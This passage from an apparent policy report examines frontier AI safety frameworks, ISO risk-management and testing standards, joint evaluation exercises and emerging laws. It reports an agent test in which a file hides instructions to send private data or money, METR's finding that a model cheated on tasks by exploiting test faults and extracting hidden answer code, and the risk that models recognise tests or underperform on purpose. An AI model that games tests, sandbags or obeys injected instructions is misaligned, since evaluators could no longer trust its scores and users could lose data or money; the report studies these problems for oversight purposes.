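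A voluntary promise changes this calculation only through the company's reputation. That may be enough while the promise is easy to keep, as in 2023, when no model was close to the most serious thresholds. The promise becomes harder to keep as models approach the thresholds and become more valuable, so the pressure to drop it is greatest just when it is supposed to take effect. A company also damages its reputation less by rewriting the promise in advance than by openly breaking it.

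Anthropic's argument has two weaknesses. OpenAI and Google were already strong rivals when Anthropic made its pledge, so competition was not new in 2026. Every developer can also use the same argument by pointing to the others. If one company releases a dangerous model, the next can say that its own adds little risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks already measured a model's risk relative to what competitors had released, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

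Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier promises to pause, which they called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The pattern is consistent with competitive pressure but does not prove that it caused each change. Some early thresholds may have been poorly chosen and needed correcting.

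A company could promise to pause only if its rivals do too, which would avoid the disadvantage of pausing alone. But it would need to know that the rivals had reached the same level of danger and had really stopped. That requires a shared definition of the level, a common way to measure it, and a checker they all trust. A technical standard could supply the definition and the measurement method.

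### Effects on practice and law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to changes in what companies do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which explains why the company rewrote its policy, argues that the original encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. Some companies now also use filters similar to Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also says that the stronger safeguards it introduced in May 2025 proved feasible, which weakens any competitor's claim that such measures are impractical.

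This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has an interest in showing that its policy worked. The British government's request for safety policies before the Bletchley summit may also have prompted some of these documents. But no developer had published such a framework in early 2023, and twelve had by late 2025. Some of them, such as Naver and G42, are based far from the American companies that started the practice and seem unlikely to have written one without the Seoul commitments.

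The frameworks also gave legislators a text to work from. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tying safeguards to capabilities, had argued that companies could use voluntary policies to try out rules for later regulation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the frameworks informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York, and they recommend that China require them too. A commitment can be useful to lawmakers even if some signatories ignore it, because they can see which measures at least one developer has found workable. They can also see where companies left themselves too much discretion, though a law modeled on a company framework may allow the same discretion.

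## What a company safety framework lacks as a standard

Drafters of a standard for frontier AI can draw on companies' safety frameworks and on the international risk management standards that makers of medical devices and other hazardous products have long followed. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with these standards and concludes that the frameworks and the standards could each supply much of what the other lacks.

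### Risk management step by step

Four documents are the most relevant to frontier AI:

- ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually cited as ISO 31000, gives guidelines for any organisation and any type of risk.
- ISO/IEC 23894 adapts those guidelines to AI.
- ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, is written for committees that want to include safety in a standard.
- ISO 14971 covers medical devices and goes into more detail on how a manufacturer should assess a product.

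They differ in wording and emphasis but follow much the same basic process. The table applies it to an invented case, a hospital pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein.

| Step | What the organisation does | The pump |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and criteria | Defines the product, its users and its uses, and decides how much risk is acceptable | Nurses will use it on wards; the manufacturer accepts one fatal overdose in 100 million uses |
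| Identification | Looks for everything that could cause harm, including foreseeable misuse | A nurse may enter the dose in the wrong unit |
| Analysis | Estimates how severe and how likely the harm is | The mistake would kill a patient about once in a million uses |
| Evaluation | Compares the estimate with the criteria | The risk is 100 times too high |
| Treatment | Reduces the risk, then estimates what remains | A new design accepts only one unit |
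| Review | Monitors the product in use, keeps records and updates the assessment | The manufacturer compares reported overdoses with its estimate |

The manufacturer has to set its criteria before it has any results, since otherwise it could choose a limit the pump already meets. If the risk is still too high after treatment, the manufacturer repeats the process.

The standards define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. ISO 14971 uses a similar definition to Guide 51. An AI developer could count a delayed product launch as a risk under ISO 31000, because the delay affects its commercial objectives, but not under Guide 51.

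Guide 51 also defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and bases tolerable risk on "the current values of society". Some industries set numerical thresholds for tolerable risk. In British nuclear power, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

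When a risk is too high, Guide 51 says the designer should first remove the danger from the product itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to users. Guards can fail and people may ignore instructions, but a danger removed from the design usually stays removed. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of safer design is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is more like a guard, and a usage policy is a form of instruction.

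### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, covers how an organisation runs its AI work as a whole, including but not limited to managing risk. An organisation sets objectives, which may include transparency, accountability or having enough staff who understand AI. It also determines its role, for instance as a producer, provider or customer of AI systems. This is harder for companies such as Google and Microsoft, which are both producers and providers.

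ISO says organisations cannot use ISO 31000 for certification, so ISO/IEC 42001 is more attractive to a company that wants a certificate to show customers. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how dangerous a model can be, so a developer could earn a certificate with capability thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them.

### Five frameworks compared with the standards

In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, published their comparison of that year's frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They chose these frameworks because they were among the oldest and most established. They did not score the companies, although SaferAI, which contributed to the comparison, does. They read published documents, so a company may do more internally than the comparison shows.

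#### Criteria

A framework's thresholds serve as its risk criteria, and most describe a dangerous capability or a catastrophic scenario in words. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation that sets criteria should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, keep its measurements consistent, and treat several risks that occur together. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks rarely explain such choices, or why a threshold lies where it does. Anthropic, among the most explicit, said it had loosely modelled its levels on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. That explains why there are levels, but not why a particular model belongs above or below one.

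Readers also cannot tell whether thresholds for different dangers represent the same amount of risk. OpenAI has "high" and "critical" levels, but a critical capability for cyberattacks may be much more or less likely to cause mass harm than a critical capability in another field. An executive would need to know how they compare to decide which danger to work on first.

One difficulty is that the standards are written for organisations that start from a product's intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that developers could define the context more easily for models that only their own staff use, and could learn about outside uses from contracts and monitoring after release.

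#### Identification

The standards describe how to search for risks, while the frameworks mostly start from a fixed list of risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Meta is a partial exception because it looks for new risks through workshops with outside experts and scenarios of how attackers might misuse a model.

Some companies state their conditions for including a risk, which lets outsiders argue about what the framework leaves out. OpenAI requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. These conditions exclude dangers that nobody can yet measure, as well as those that build up slowly and could later be reversed. ISO 31000 asks organisations to take account of the limits of their knowledge when they identify risks, but the company frameworks tend not to mention those limits.

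Most of the five frameworks don't define risk. OpenAI refers to "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to some baseline, and Microsoft's wording implies the same. A company that uses this definition has to state the baseline, because a model that seems dangerous compared with an internet search may seem harmless compared with a competitor's model.

#### Analysis

Developers rely mainly on tests of what a model can do. Their frameworks give more practical guidance than the standards on when to test thoroughly. Anthropic begins with an initial assessment and goes deeper if the results warrant it, and Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous capability before running a full assessment. Guide 51 gives detailed guidance on analysing risk but doesn't include this kind of early screening. Google also gives models extra tools during tests to approximate the systems people will later build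 with those models.

However, the frameworks seldom explain how to turn a test result into an estimate of risk. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of the questions in a virology test correctly. Guide 51 would require an estimate of how much more likely the model makes an attack and how many people the attack might harm. A framework usually compares the score with a capability threshold instead. If a company also has expert opinions and red-teaming results, readers generally can't tell how much weight it gives each.

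A similar gap appears when a developer relies on earlier tests. Under ISO 14971, a medical device manufacturer may use the analysis of a similar device only after systematically checking how the differences could affect safety. Meta uses comparable models to decide which tests to run, and Anthropic asks whether a new model is "notably more capable" than earlier ones. Neither framework makes clear whether the company systematically checks how differences between the models could affect safety.

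#### Evaluation and treatment

Frameworks are most concrete about the decision that follows a risk assessment. Meta's thresholds determine whether it stops development, withholds the model or releases it. Anthropic assigns each capability threshold a set of safeguards. ISO 31000 lists more general options, such as doing nothing further or analysing the risk again.

Guide 51 requires two separate judgements, one before safeguards and one after. Without the second, a company might treat adding a safeguard as proof that the model is safe enough. Microsoft makes both judgements, but Ziosi and colleagues found this less common elsewhere. Microsoft also considers whether a model's added benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This test is looser than a fixed limit because a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk.

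The frameworks contain safeguards that are rare in the AI standards, including filters against misuse and gradual release to more users. But companies tend to list measures they may use without saying how they will implement them. OpenAI was unusual in explaining how it would select safeguards and judge whether they were sufficient.

#### Responsibility and review

Under ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, top management is accountable for managing risk, and a separate body oversees that work. The company frameworks come fairly close to this arrangement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decide whether certain measures are sufficient and share their plans with the board, while a committee of OpenAI's board has an oversight role. Most of the five frameworks contain little about whether the people responsible will have enough staff and money.

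Some frameworks also include measures that the general standards lack. Microsoft and Anthropic provide for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. OpenAI's framework provides for outside tests, which are also rare in the standards. Companies decide when outsiders take part and how much they may examine.

All the standards require regular review, and most companies promise to update their frameworks. A standard would also require the company to show that an update makes its risk management more suitable, adequate and effective. This requirement would have been useful for the revisions Zhu studied, many of which weakened existing commitments.

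### What the standards cannot supply

Rewriting the frameworks in ISO's language would not be enough. The general standards are abstract, and most were written for narrower AI systems or without AI in mind. They also change slowly. The current edition of ISO 31000 replaced one from 2009, and ISO marked it for revision only in October 2024. Some developers, by comparison, have rewritten their frameworks more than once in a year.

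ISO 31000 also lets each organisation set its own risk criteria, so a developer could follow every step and still accept a risk that most people would reject. Guide 51's reference to society's values suggests that society should choose the limit, but the guide does not specify who would make that choice.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) goes through the same process and lists the unsolved problems. It sorts them into three types: those where scientists lack agreement, those where frontier AI does not fit established risk management, and those where people know broadly what to do but do not do it. A committee planning a standard could start on the last type right away, for example by requiring developers to apply their criteria consistently, while the scientific problems need research first.

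Capability thresholds use a model's abilities as a proxy for risk, so they leave out conditions outside the model, such as how many people want to carry out an attack and how well others can defend against it. The same capability could therefore become more or less dangerous without any change in the model. These thresholds are also of little use for harms such as discrimination, which performance tests may not reveal.

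Developers also use different baselines for marginal risk. They may compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If a rule allows a small increase over the previous model, risk can grow with every release. For example, under a limit of 5 additional expected deaths a year per model, five successive models that each add 4 would all pass, and together they would add 20. European transport regulation has a similar comparative principle, but it prevents this growth by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one.

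Developers also often leave no safety margin between the estimated risk and the limit to allow for testing mistakes or failed safeguards. They have little evidence of how well many safeguards work over time, and a public competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Attackers can often restore abilities that a developer has tried to remove from a finished model. Filtering the training data seems more promising for complex scientific knowledge than for simpler tendencies such as toxic language, so Guide 51's preference for safer design may hold for some dangers but not others.

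Frameworks also judge each danger separately, and most don't say how to combine the risks. A model that falls just below the limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would pass each test, but its total risk may still be unacceptable. Adding the risks requires a common unit, which is hard to find when one harm is deaths and another is lost privacy. Older industries sometimes accept an increase in one risk in exchange for an equal or greater reduction elsewhere, but it is unclear whether this should apply to AI. A developer could cite an unrelated improvement to excuse a new danger.

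### A shared list of precursor capabilities

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing the companies' separate thresholds with a standard taxonomy of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. To take an invented example, the precursors to a model copying itself to another computer without permission would include getting hold of its own weights and finding a machine able to run them. The taxonomy would order such skills from the most basic to those closest to a catastrophe, and each developer would commit in advance to safeguards at particular points.

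Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that small skills are easier to define and test than phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", from OpenAI's 2023 framework. Testing for these skills would also give earlier warning, and outsiders could compare companies that use the same list. Developers would first seek agreement on the list through the Frontier Model Forum. A national standards body or SC 42 would then turn it into a formal standard that companies and laws could refer to.

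The strongest objection is that researchers may not understand AI capabilities well enough. Experts could disagree about which skills lead to a catastrophe, and new models could make a list of those skills obsolete before a committee approves it. It might be quicker to agree on clearer definitions of companies' existing thresholds. Pistillo replies that developers could start with the parts experts agree on, and cites an industry consortium's method for measuring the energy efficiency of computer servers, which later became part of an ISO/IEC standard. The comparison is limited because engineers can measure a server's electricity use far more directly than a model's ability to deceive.

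A precursor is also necessary for a dangerous capability but not sufficient. If a reliable test shows that a model lacks one, that is good evidence that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. But a model with all the known precursors may still be harmless, and the list alone would not show how likely or severe the harm is. A shared taxonomy would therefore make thresholds more uniform without linking them to risk.

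Pistillo's second recommendation addresses part of this. Companies would write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. They would do this at fixed stages and proceed only if the argument succeeded. Nuclear power and aviation use similar documents. But the open-problems paper warns that a safety case cannot rule out unknown dangers and may create false confidence in a technology that changes so quickly.

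### A limit on biological misuse: a worked example

In Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. A standard could replace that promise with a requirement such as "a developer shall not release a model that would add more than 5 expected deaths a year from deliberate biological attacks, compared with a world without the model."

The limit of 5 and the baseline figures are invented. Suppose that without the model there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 a year. If the model multiplies the chance of an attack by *u* and does not change the death toll, it adds 10 × (*u* − 1) expected deaths a year. It stays within the limit if *u* is at most 1.5.

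#### The laboratory trial

No one has measured *u* directly, but one experiment measured something related. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

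The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with LLMs succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent), which was not a significant difference. More people succeeded at growing cells with LLMs (69 per cent) than without them (55 per cent), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. LLM users also tended to get further through the individual steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials.

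So few people finished that, by the researchers' estimate, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results from all tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that LLMs would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

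The table inserts this estimate and two other results from the trial into the requirement, as if each were the multiplier for attacks.

| Result from the trial | Multiplier (95% interval) | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical estimate for a typical task | 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62) | 4 (−2.6 to 16.2) |
| Statistical estimate for the three core tasks | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 3.2 (−3.1 to 13.5) |
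| Simple comparison of people who finished the core tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −2.1 (−7.6 to 16.2) |

A negative number would mean the model prevents deaths, for example because bad advice makes would-be attackers fail. All three central estimates are below the limit of 5, but the upper ends of their ranges are far above it. For the first row, a rough calculation assuming a log-normal distribution gives about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure exceeds the limit. The trial therefore cannot establish whether the developer meets the requirement.

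#### From a laboratory task to an attack

The calculation also makes the large assumption that help with a laboratory task is the same as help with an attack. Participants worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified, in a fully equipped laboratory stocked with materials. An attacker would have to obtain the materials and equipment, complete the work as a single project, spread the result and avoid being caught.

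This could make the real multiplier larger or smaller. If an attack depended on three independent steps and a model made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise to about 2.7 times its original level, and the model would add 17 expected deaths. But if only a fifth of the original risk came from novices and the model gave no help to trained scientists, it would add 0.8 expected deaths. The model might also persuade more people to attempt an attack, which a trial with paid volunteers cannot measure.

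Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Newer models may give better advice, and people may get better at using them. Participants used models without the companies' filters, and those filters could lower the risk. If filters halved the added risk in the first row of the table, the estimate would fall to 2 deaths, but its upper end would still be 8.1.

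#### What the standard would have to fix

A usable version of this requirement would have to prescribe at least the following:

- The baseline. If another developer put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.2 per cent, the same model would add 8 deaths and fail. The baseline also needs a fixed date, or risk could creep upwards with each new model.
- The attackers and the route to harm. Developers would need a common set of scenarios, from novices to trained groups, and a method for estimating how help with each step changes the chance of a complete attack.
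- The evidence. The standard would have to say which tests or trials count, how large they must be, and how old they may be. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, by which time developers had released newer models.
- The state of the model. A test without safeguards shows the danger if thieves steal the model or users get round its filters. A test with them is closer to ordinary use.
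- The rule for uncertainty. If only the central estimate counts, the model in the first row passes. If the upper end must also be below the limit, it fails.

A committee might also reject expected deaths as the measure, because a 0.1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected toll as ten certain deaths, yet many people would consider the possible catastrophe worse. It could instead limit the yearly probability of any attack above a certain size, much as aviation limits the probability of a catastrophic failure. In this example, a multiplier of 1.4 would raise that probability from 0.1 to 0.14 per cent.

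Guide 51 asks drafters to decide whether the committee will assess the risk itself, for hazards it already knows, or leave this to the companies that use the standard. The committee could make companies' results comparable by choosing the baseline and scenarios itself. But some of the best information about potential attackers is probably secret, and governments are unlikely to share it with a committee that includes rival countries and AI companies' employees.

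## Standards for testing AI models, 2024 to 2026

The commitments of 2023 and 2024 all depend on tests. A developer has to measure what a model can do to tell whether it has reached a capability threshold, and outsiders need to know how the developer measured it to check the result. By late 2026 the safety institutes, the developers' association and SC 42 had all published or drafted documents on testing. Most contain advice, and none specifies a complete test for a dangerous capability.

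### What a test standard must fix

In a typical test, evaluators give a model a set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, and score the results. Researchers call a widely shared set of tasks a benchmark. For two laboratories to reach the same verdict on a model, a standard has to specify at least six things.

| Element | What the standard must settle | What can go wrong otherwise |
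|---|---|---|
| Task set | Which tasks to use, how hard they are, and whether developers can see them beforehand | The tasks have little to do with the danger, or the model has trained on the answers |
| Prompting and equipment | Instructions, tools, computing budget, and whether safeguards are on | Evaluators mistake a poor set-up for a weak model |
| Number of runs | How many tasks, and how many attempts at each | Chance decides the result |
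| Scoring rule | What counts as success, and who or what judges it | Two laboratories score the same answer differently |
| Uncertainty | How to calculate the range around a score, and how to compare it with a limit | A small difference looks meaningful |
| Independence | Who runs the test, who pays, and who can change the report | The developer publishes only favourable results |

Suppose a model answers half of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a larger field, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true score runs from about 40 to 60 per cent. With 400 questions, the interval narrows to about 45 to 55 per cent. Repeating the same 100 questions would reduce the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but would not show how well it answers other questions.

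How evaluators count attempts can matter even more. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of five scores 20 per cent on average. If it gets ten independent attempts and needs only one success, its chance of passing is 89 per cent. The 89 per cent figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 20 per cent figure to a hospital that needs a correct answer the first time.

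### The Network's joint tests

In the Network's first joint test, in autumn 2024, three institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore initially measured 89.9 per cent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The institutes exchanged code and records and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write while reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

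On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 when tested by the British institute, 77.5 by Singapore's and 82.7 by the American one. For this test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions. If a rule had required safeguards for any model scoring 80 or more, only the American result would have triggered it.

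The second exercise, in February 2025, covered safeguards in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists every member of the Network except the United States as a participant. The institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts about privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime, and with attempts to get round safeguards. The English set had 699 prompts. Another language model judged the responses, and people then checked its judgements. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

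The automatic judge was useful for a first assessment, but people still had to review subtle cases. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, models began with a warning and then gave partial instructions for something harmful. Some human judges were also inconsistent, changing their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. The published results come from a single run per language, although the institutes had checked a few languages with repeated runs.

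A third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email to carry out a task in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The same nine members took part.

Agents are harder to score because the evaluator has to judge a whole series of actions. In one type of task, a user asks for something harmless, but a file contains a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a third party. The agent fails if it carries out any part of the hidden instruction or refuses the user's request. In the tests for fraud and leaks, the institutes used simulated tools to prevent real damage, which made the tests less realistic.

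The institutes treated method as more important than results in all three exercises. None of the exercises dealt with biological weapons or models that evade human control, the main dangers ministers had identified at Seoul.

### The Network's guidance of July 2026

The Network, whose new name is abbreviated NAAIMES, drew on some of this experience for its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks and have software, often another language model, score the answers.

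Evaluators should first define what they want to measure and check that the benchmark measures it. They then adjust prompts and settings to bring out the model's abilities, a process called capability elicitation. Too little elicitation makes the model look weaker than it is. But if evaluators tune the prompts on the questions they use for the final score, that score may not hold for new questions.

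To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators should use two to five questions to explore the model's behaviour, 70 to 80 per cent of the benchmark to refine their set-up, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. They should also run several trials per question, report the uncertainty, record whether safeguards were on, and compare the automatic judge with human judges on a sample of answers.

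The document is only advisory, and it omits much of what a frontier developer would need. It doesn't cover tests of agents or safeguards, or trials that measure how much a model helps people, such as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still not know whether a score indicates danger. It sets no rules on who may pay evaluators or approve their reports. AISI says the Network will next work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

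### The Frontier Model Forum's reports

The developers' own association has dealt more directly with dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three types of assessment that its members use:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an earlier one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that the developer already considered safe, it probably poses no greater biological risk.
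- A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill that experts think attackers lack. For a biological attack by novices, that might be practical laboratory work.
- A threat simulation has people attempt a large part of an attack in a safe form, some with the model and some without it, and measures how much the model helps.

A developer can start by comparing a model with an earlier one and move to methods that take more work only if the comparison can't rule out the danger. This saves effort on weaker models, but if the developer was wrong about the earlier model, it may repeat the mistake with every model it compares to that one.

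The Forum calls its report a snapshot of current practice and accepts that other methods may be equally valid if they rigorously link evidence to conclusions. An auditor therefore could not fail a company for departing from the report's methods. The report does not cover outside assessments, but it recommends some separation between the staff who assess a model and those who develop it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that the science of measuring AI safety is "still relatively immature" and that researchers have little consensus to draw on. It recommends varying the wording of prompts, since small changes can greatly affect scores, and testing both the underlying model and the finished product with its safeguards.

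### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

SC 42 is responsible for the ISO/IEC 42119 series, the formal standards on AI testing, and writes it with the ISO and IEC subcommittee on software engineering. In November 2025, ISO (2025) published part 2, an overview that applies an older series on software testing to AI. According to its opening pages, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025), testers should choose tests based on the system's risks, and the document covers test processes, records, data quality and model testing.

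Part 2 applies to AI systems of every kind, so it has little detail on chatbots and similar products. Part 8 is meant to fill this gap for systems that produce text in response to a prompt. It covers red-teaming, how red-teaming relates to benchmarks, and how to interpret the results. SC 42 discussed Singapore's proposal for part 8 at an April 2026 meeting attended by more than 35 national bodies, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). In June, ISO still listed part 8 at an early stage, with a working draft ready.

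The proposal for part 8 in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* excludes specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts, so two laboratories could meet the future requirements with very different amounts of testing.

| Document | Subject | Requirements or advice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network guidance | Automated tests with existing benchmarks | Advice | Completed in July 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | How developers assess dangerous capabilities | Advice | Published |
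| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | Requirements and guidance | Published in November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Guidance | At the publication stage, according to MLCommons |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Guidance | Project since April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Generative text systems | Requirements and guidance | Working draft in June 2026 |

DIN, the German standards body, gives the start date for part 7 on its project page, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops benchmarks, reports that parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. MLCommons is also helping to write part 8, and invites others to join because "standards are made by those in the room". Its experience is useful to the committee, but it also has an interest in getting its own methods into the text.

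All four ISO/IEC documents are Technical Specifications rather than full international standards. A company can claim to meet the requirements in part 2, but that would mainly show that it planned and recorded its tests properly. Part 2 sets no safety limit that a frontier model must pass.

### One model with three scores

GPT-5.6 Sol's score in METR's June 2026 test of the OpenAI model depended heavily on the scoring rule. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need for the task, not how long the model can keep running.

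METR (2026) found that the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
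|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks legitimately if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks. This made the estimate so uncertain that the top of its range reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

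If a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours (about one working week), GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the limit under METR's usual rule but above it under either of the other two rules.

METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but another laboratory could not reproduce it the way it could repeat a test.

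The case also shows how hard it is to combine independence with access. OpenAI gave METR confidential information and the model's unedited reasoning, and in return METR needed OpenAI's review and approval for its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

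The Network's guidance, published a month later, suggests ways to prevent or detect cheating, such as cutting off internet access and scanning the records. But it has no rule for scoring cheating that still occurs, so it would not have determined the score.

### Models that recognise tests, and benchmarks that wear out

A model may behave differently when something in a prompt suggests that it is being tested. Evaluators sometimes see in the model's written reasoning that it has detected a test, but NAAIMES warns that a model may detect one without mentioning it. The model could then behave more safely than in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse on a dangerous task. The Forum also lists deliberate underperformance as a possible cause of low scores.

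The car industry has had a similar problem. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. The European Union later added tests on public roads. The nearest equivalent for AI would be tests that closely resemble real use, together with monitoring after release. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, so investigators could look for it in the code. A language model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure this recognition when the model's output doesn't mention it.

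Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between leading models once they all score close to the maximum. The institutes acknowledged that this had probably already happened with two of the three benchmarks in their 2024 test. The questions may also have been in the models' training data, which would raise their scores without making them more capable.

International standards take so long to write that a benchmark named in one might be useless by the time the standard is published. Specifying how to choose and replace benchmark tasks would be safer. The Forum suggests publishing some of the questions and hiding the rest, so that experts can judge their quality but developers cannot train on all of them. Somebody would still have to keep the hidden questions, and developers would have to trust that the questions were fair.

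### Whether to standardise now

The argument for waiting is that a standard could lock in poor methods. UK AISI described model evaluations in October 2024 as "a new and rapidly evolving science". If a committee made current methods compulsory, laboratories might have to keep using them after better ones appeared, and a developer could cite a passed test that experts no longer trusted. For example, the Network calls its percentages for dividing questions a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark doesn't need 70 to 80 per cent of its questions for tuning. Making that share compulsory could waste thousands of questions.

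Supporters of early standards reply that rules on procedure and reporting can be set before there is agreement on limits. The proposal for part 8 argues that current methods are fragmented and inconsistent, and that developers increasingly want standards. The Canadian safety institute's article *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) says that informed decisions and meaningful oversight require good reporting. The institute would still let evaluators withhold some details, such as data on dangerous weapons or methods that bypassed a safeguard.

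The Network's first joint test supports starting with standards for procedure and reporting. Three governments got different results for the same model, and they found the cause because they had recorded their choices and shared their code. They did not need to agree on a limit to how capable a model may be. A standard could require such records now. It could also require evaluators to write down their plan before testing, which would make it harder to try several set-ups and publish only the most convenient result.

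However, full reporting would not make the results comparable if each laboratory still chose its own prompts and tasks. A regulator would also still have all three of METR's figures, and would need a rule for cheating before it could apply a limit. The right rule depends on the danger. Stealing the answer shouldn't count as success if the concern is that a model could do long research projects by itself, but it may be evidence of the dangerous ability if the concern is that the model could break into computer systems.

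## How laws took up the commitments, 2025 and 2026

At Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since turned versions of that promise into legal duties for the largest developers. None of these laws contains a complete test or a numerical limit on risk. The EU leaves these details to a code of practice and to standards that its standards bodies have not yet written, while the American states leave them largely to the developers.

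### The AI Act and models with systemic risk

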